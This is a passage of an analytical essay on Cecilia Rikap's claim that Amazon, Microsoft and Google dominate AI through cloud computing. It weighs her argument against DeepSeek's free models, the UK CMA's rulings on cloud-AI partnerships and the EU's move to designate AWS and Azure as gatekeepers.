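Rikap argues that large technology companies have learned to profit from open-source software, which anyone can use and change, by giving away one product and earning from another that goes with it. Google gave phone makers its Android operating system and negotiated with them to pre-install its app store, Google Play, where developers pay Google a fee on their sales. Google also released TensorFlow, a library of machine learning code, which became almost a standard and encouraged programmers to write software that works well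 with Google's products. By 2018, 41 per cent of the people contributing to TensorFlow worked outside Google.

Android is a much stronger example than TensorFlow because Google controls the app store and collects the fee. Nobody has to pay Google to use TensorFlow, and Meta's competing library, PyTorch, also became a standard.

Meta published the parameters of its Llama models, the numbers that a model learns in training, but not the training data. Other companies could run and adapt the models but not easily reproduce them. Companies with more than 700 million active users needed a separate licence. Meta does not rent out a cloud of its own, and Rikap points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn money when customers run Llama on those companies' servers.

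The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a good test of this last point in early 2025, when it released its R1 model free of charge. The American cloud companies quickly offered it to their customers. They charged for the servers R1 ran on, whereas with other models they charge for the text produced, according to Victor's *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek*. Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar argued more generally in *DeepSeek's R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models* that as models get cheaper, companies use them more and need more cloud computing.

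Free models earn money for cloud providers, but they also make it easier for customers to leave one. Campus Technology's *AWS, Microsoft, Google, Others Make DeepSeek-R1 AI Model Available on Their Platforms* (2025) reports that smaller providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI offered R1 at a fixed price per unit of text. A customer unhappy with Azure's prices could run the same model through one of these providers. Hosting R1 also gave Microsoft no say in what DeepSeek would build next.

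### Building without the cloud giants

Rikap writes that no existing organisation can produce advanced AI models without technology controlled by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and she would add Nvidia to the list for its chips. The claim is wrong about the three cloud giants. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI in 2026, has its own large data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It has 3 per cent of the world cloud market, according to Synergy, and Anthropic is one of its customers. But the capacity it rents to Anthropic runs on Nvidia's chips, so SpaceX still depends on a company on Rikap's longer list.

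The Chinese companies are a less clear case. DeepSeek had at least 10,000 Nvidia chips of its own, worth about $80 million, but it probably also rented computing from Chinese and foreign cloud companies, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Customers can use its models without an American cloud or chip, since Huawei runs them on its own cloud and processors, the South China Morning Post reported. Huawei said the models performed as well on its processors as on the best chips from elsewhere, but MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judged that Chinese AI chips did not yet match Nvidia's.

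These cases are consistent with a narrower version of Rikap's claim. A university or an ordinary startup cannot build an advanced model alone, because it lacks the money and the chips. Musk's companies have both, and Chinese developers can use domestic cloud providers, including Alibaba, the largest provider outside the United States.

Common Wealth published Rikap's reply in June 2025 as *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, a briefing on why the American cloud giants benefit from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. According to Common Wealth's summary, its central claim is that competition in AI favours the American companies that dominate the cloud. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues similarly in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that the companies that rent out computing are best placed to gain because developers need ever more of it.

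The reply shifts the argument from who can build a model to who earns money when people use it. It holds for a business that runs DeepSeek's model on Azure, but not for one that uses Huawei's cloud or its own servers. So far the market figures support Rikap. Quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure rose from $68 billion in late 2023 to $168 billion in late 2026, and the three companies kept about the same share despite DeepSeek's free models and Musk's entry into the business.

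## The report's remedies and what competition authorities have done

Rikap makes only two remarks about competition law in her Common Wealth report, although it seems the obvious remedy if three companies earn most of the money from AI computing no matter who builds the models. She writes that antitrust offices have still not dealt with the monopolisation of AI, and that governments missed the chance to regulate the use of corporate venture capital to steer startups because they passed AI rules without reforming antitrust law. She proposes no legal test for this kind of control, no size threshold for reviewing investments, and no plan to break up any company.

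The first remark was already too sweeping when the report came out in May 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had been investigating Microsoft and OpenAI since December 2023, and the FTC had begun studying the AI partnerships in January, but neither inquiry had yet restricted anything.

### The June 2024 article

A month later, Rikap made the argument more fully in an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Antitrust Policy and Artificial Intelligence: Some Neglected Issues*. She argues that authorities concentrate on mergers between companies in the same market, and so overlook deals that bring in technology or staff from elsewhere. Her example is Nuance, which sold medical transcription through the cloud. Microsoft had no comparable product when it agreed in 2021 to buy Nuance for $19.7 billion. Microsoft now sells Nuance's technology on Azure, including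 a popular voice-to-text service for radiologists.

Minority investments are even easier to miss. Many startups have nothing to sell when a cloud company invests in them, and others sell products that complement the investor's, such as language models that run on its cloud. Rikap argues that Microsoft also gains from backing several competing startups. Each has to specialise to keep up with the others, so none grows into a rival to Microsoft, and Microsoft can point to its investments in OpenAI's competitors when anyone suspects collusion.

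Rikap exaggerates how much competition law ignores complementary products. Authorities consider whether a merged company could deny its rivals something they need, and the CMA's main concern about Microsoft and OpenAI was that other cloud companies might lose access to OpenAI's models. She also says that cloud companies avoid scrutiny by hiring a startup's staff instead of buying the company, as Microsoft did in 2024 with two of Inflection AI's three founders and many of its employees. The CMA later reviewed that deal as a merger but cleared it.

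The article is weakest on partnerships between large companies. Rikap treats two of Microsoft's partnerships as collusive. Oracle runs its cloud services inside Microsoft's data centres, and SAP sells its business software on Azure, where Microsoft sells a competing product. Collusion normally means that competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and she gives no evidence that these companies did.

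Rikap recommends that antitrust agencies map who helps to produce knowledge and who turns it into assets, so that they can act before a company abuses its position. Such maps could help an agency decide where to look, but they would not prove that a company had directed anyone, for the same reasons that her own maps of investors and co-authors do not.

### Public data on public terms

The 2024 report focuses mainly on public alternatives to commercial AI. Several of its proposals concern data. Rikap wants the law to require developers of foundation models to publish their training data and the variables they use to manage it. She also complains that no regulation covers what companies do with users' prompts. This overlooks European data protection law, which applies to any personal information in a prompt.

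Rikap proposes that technology companies get access to public data only if they share their own datasets for public research. Her example is GraphCast, a weather model that Google trained on past weather data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public body, and described in *Science* in November 2023. She argues that even when a company releases such a model openly, it has learned something about AI from public data and can sell improved forecasts through its cloud.

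Reciprocity is part of a broader principle, data solidarity, which Rikap takes from the health policy scholars Ilona Kickbusch and Barbara Prainsack. They argue that individual freedom depends on collective goods, so people don't have to choose between individual privacy and public health. Rikap suggests that the World Health Organization could look after anonymised health data from many countries and release extracts only for research that serves the public good and whose results stay public. In Britain, the health service's app could ask patients whether they wanted to share their data, tell them who would use it and for what, and make it easy to refuse. She thinks the government has been moving the other way, and cites the £480 million contract for the health service's data platform that the American company Palantir won in 2023.

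Public contracts could apply the same principle. A company that rents out bicycles for a city would have to give the council its route data, which would show where to put bike lanes, but should never collect data on individual riders.

The bicycle proposal is the easiest to carry out, because a council can write the condition into its next contract. The health records proposal is harder, because somebody has to hold the identifiable records before anyone can anonymise them, and a single international store would be an attractive target for thieves. Requiring public results would not stop the cloud giants from benefiting, since they could also use the published findings and models. Rikap argues that they are better placed than others to profit from what is freely available.

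### A public AI institution

Rikap's largest proposal is a public research institution, ideally international, that would build foundation models for the public good. She lists five conditions for attracting researchers back from the technology companies, all beginning with P:

- a clear purpose
- enough processing power, which other public research projects could also use
- access to public datasets
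- adequate pay, which may mean raising academic salaries generally
- peers, meaning hundreds of experienced colleagues and not one professor with a group of juniors

She bases the last condition on OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which lists 276 authors and includes Microsoft staff and outside testers in its acknowledgments. She argues that if a model needs more than 300 people, no startup or university can be expected to build one alone. But Mistral had only a few dozen employees in May 2024, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, and it had already released several foundation models.

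Processing power is the harder condition to meet. Rikap gives no budget, but notes that the £300 million Britain had committed to its AI Research Resource, a public computing facility, was about half of what Google spent on a single data centre in 2022. Costs have risen much higher since. The Stargate project, announced in January 2025 to build data centres for OpenAI, planned an initial investment of $100 billion. The rent Anthropic has agreed to pay for its data centres averages about $25 billion a year, so Britain's £300 million would cover less than a week of it.

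A public institution would need tens of billions of dollars a year to match the leading companies, and governments would have to keep funding it at that level through changes of power. The institution would also buy many of its chips from Nvidia, so it would still depend on the industry.

Most of the uses Rikap has in mind do not require a frontier model. She wants AI to balance supply and demand on electricity grids, predict wildfires, and study how living conditions affect health. Specialised models could do much of this, and the institution could adapt free language models such as DeepSeek's for the rest. This is far more realistic than a plan that depends on a frontier model, but it would not affect the cloud giants' main business.

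### Material influence

While Rikap was proposing alternatives, the CMA was examining whether something close to her idea of control fell within British merger law. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the authority can review a deal only if it meets three conditions. The two businesses must have come under common ownership or control. The target must have had UK sales above a threshold, £70 million in the 2024 cases, or the two must together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. And the CMA must refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of the deal becoming known. The CMA assesses whether the deal harms competition separately, after establishing that it can review it.

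The law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of votes. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine another company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

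The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a company can have material influence over another without owning shares, if a commercial agreement makes the other economically dependent on it. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA said that a contract for computing or distribution can confer material influence if it makes an AI developer so dependent that the cloud company can sway the developer's commercial decisions. Exclusivity and limits on how the developer sells its technology would count towards that.

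British law already recognises control without ownership, but defines it more narrowly than Rikap does. Dependence on a supplier counts only if the supplier can use it to influence decisions, and taking a share of the profits does not count by itself.

### The British rulings

The CMA examined four partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and found that it could not review any of them as mergers.

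| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the case failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | UK sales and share of supply too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No increase to de facto control |

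Mistral was the simplest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million as part of a €120 million bond issue, and its investment would convert into less than 1 per cent of the company. Microsoft had no board seat and no veto. Mistral got most of its computing from other suppliers and could sell its models elsewhere. These findings give little support to the idea that Microsoft controlled Mistral.

In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA again considered the substance of the claim that Google had influence over Anthropic, and rejected it. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and Anthropic bought computing and raised money from several companies. Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The CMA also read many internal documents,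 which showed frequent contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

One detail in that decision does support Rikap's argument. Google obtained its consultation rights in a side letter whose first version dates from October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon, and so could not have assessed them earlier.

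Amazon had similar rights as well as its convertible notes, and it was Anthropic's main cloud supplier. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA said that these terms could in principle contribute to material influence. But it did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied a quarter. The ruling therefore doesn't answer Rikap, who asks that same question. Anthropic has since grown so much that its sales would probably exceed the threshold, but the CMA could review a new deal only if it gave Amazon more control than it had before.

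### Microsoft and OpenAI

The fourth case matters most because OpenAI is Rikap's main example. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft admitted. The time limit for acting against Microsoft for acquiring that influence had passed, but the CMA could still consider whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, perhaps by helping to restore Altman in November 2023.

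It concluded that Microsoft had influenced those events but had not driven them. OpenAI's board told Microsoft of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before announcing it. Microsoft's offer to hire him and his staff may have been necessary for his return, but so was the threat by most employees to resign. Microsoft also never used its right, under its 2019 and 2021 agreements, to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent.

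The CMA found stronger influence in everyday business. It saw cases where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to affect OpenAI's commercial policy, and evidence that Microsoft's power over OpenAI's computing supply had made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA redacted most of the details from its published decision. OpenAI at first told the inquiry that Microsoft did not have even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs and gave examples of its use. By then OpenAI was preparing to restructure and had its own reasons to want Microsoft's rights reduced.

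However, OpenAI found new investors, made a deal with Apple and obtained the right to use other suppliers' computing. According to the CMA, OpenAI also made its own decisions about which models to develop and what research to pursue. This counts against Rikap's claim that Microsoft steered OpenAI's research, although the CMA's decision does not cover the origins of ChatGPT. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but not the power to determine its policy. "Satellite" is too strong for this relationship, but Rikap was right that Microsoft had much more power than an ordinary investor.

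The ruling also illustrates the gap in the law that Rikap describes. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time the CMA had a reason, the deadline had passed. A partnership that begins early and deepens slowly can escape review at every stage. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

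The inquiry's length was also a problem. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that it took 15 months to resolve what was mainly a question of jurisdiction, and the companies changed their agreement in that time. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*, the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC that the CMA had been "defanged", pointing to the government's call for regulators to support economic growth. The CMA's published reasoning doesn't show political pressure, but the CMA did rely on changes to the computing contract that the companies had announced only six weeks before the decision.

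### The European Union

The European Commission also declined to treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Fortune (2024) reported that regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. EU merger law applies only when one company gains lasting "decisive influence" over another, a standard closer to Britain's de facto control. It has no equivalent of Britain's material influence test, so a deal like Microsoft's could fall outside EU merger law even if the facts were undisputed.

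The Commission has since used a different law for cloud services, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts standing obligations on "gatekeepers", platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper has bought or controlled another company. It opened an investigation into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and announced on 25 June 2026 that, in its preliminary view, both should be designated as gatekeepers.

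Neither AWS nor Azure meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (*欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*). The Commission relied instead on their position as the two largest cloud services in the EU, their many users and the high cost of switching. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that much of the growth in demand for AI stays within Amazon's and Microsoft's ecosystems. These findings are very close to Rikap's argument about lock-in.

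The Commission had drafted the decision by 2 October and planned to adopt it in November, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. The companies would then have six months to comply, until around May 2027. They could have to sell services separately and make them work with competitors' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. That would help a startup that wants to leave Azure after its credits run out. It would not affect Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, and the investigation does not cover Google's cloud.

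### Funding rivals or separating them

Google and Amazon have both financed Anthropic while developing competing models of their own, Gemini and Titan. The best argument for such partnerships is that without the money and computing power they provide, the cloud giants might have been the only companies able to build leading models. In its decision on OpenAI, the CMA accepts that partnerships can bring significant benefits by giving developers scarce inputs and helping them sell their models sooner and more widely. Microsoft defended itself in similar terms after the Mistral ruling, calling investment and partnership "essential to new players in the AI economy", as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*. MLex adds that the CMA's dependency test is vague enough to cast doubt on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI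 developer, and may discourage such investments.

The argument is strongest for the early years, when few others would risk billions on an AI laboratory. By October 2024 OpenAI could raise $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and borrow up to $4.4 billion more from banks. The argument also justifies the funding better than the conditions attached to it. Amazon and Google supplied Anthropic without exclusive contracts, so Microsoft's exclusivity was not necessary for financing a competitor, and an authority could forbid it while allowing the investment.

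Supporters of structural separation want to go further and stop a company from competing with businesses that depend on it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began studying the AI partnerships, made the general case in a 2019 law review article, *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. She argued that a dominant platform that sells its own products alongside other companies' has a conflict of interest and can exploit it to strengthen its position. The cloud giants have this conflict with Anthropic, whose models they sell beside their own. Separation would remove the motive for abuse, while rules against abuse need constant supervision. That supervision can be laborious, as it was when the CMA spent 15 months with the OpenAI documents.

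The effect of separation depends on what cloud companies would have to give up. If they had to sell their stakes in AI developers, Anthropic would have different shareholders but would still owe Amazon and Google its minimum payments for computing. By Rikap's theory, the cloud companies would keep most of their power, because it does not come from ownership. If they had to stop making models, the conflict of interest would largely disappear. But Gemini, one of the few models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, would also disappear unless Google could spin it off as a viable company, which would need to rent a lot of computing, probably from Google.
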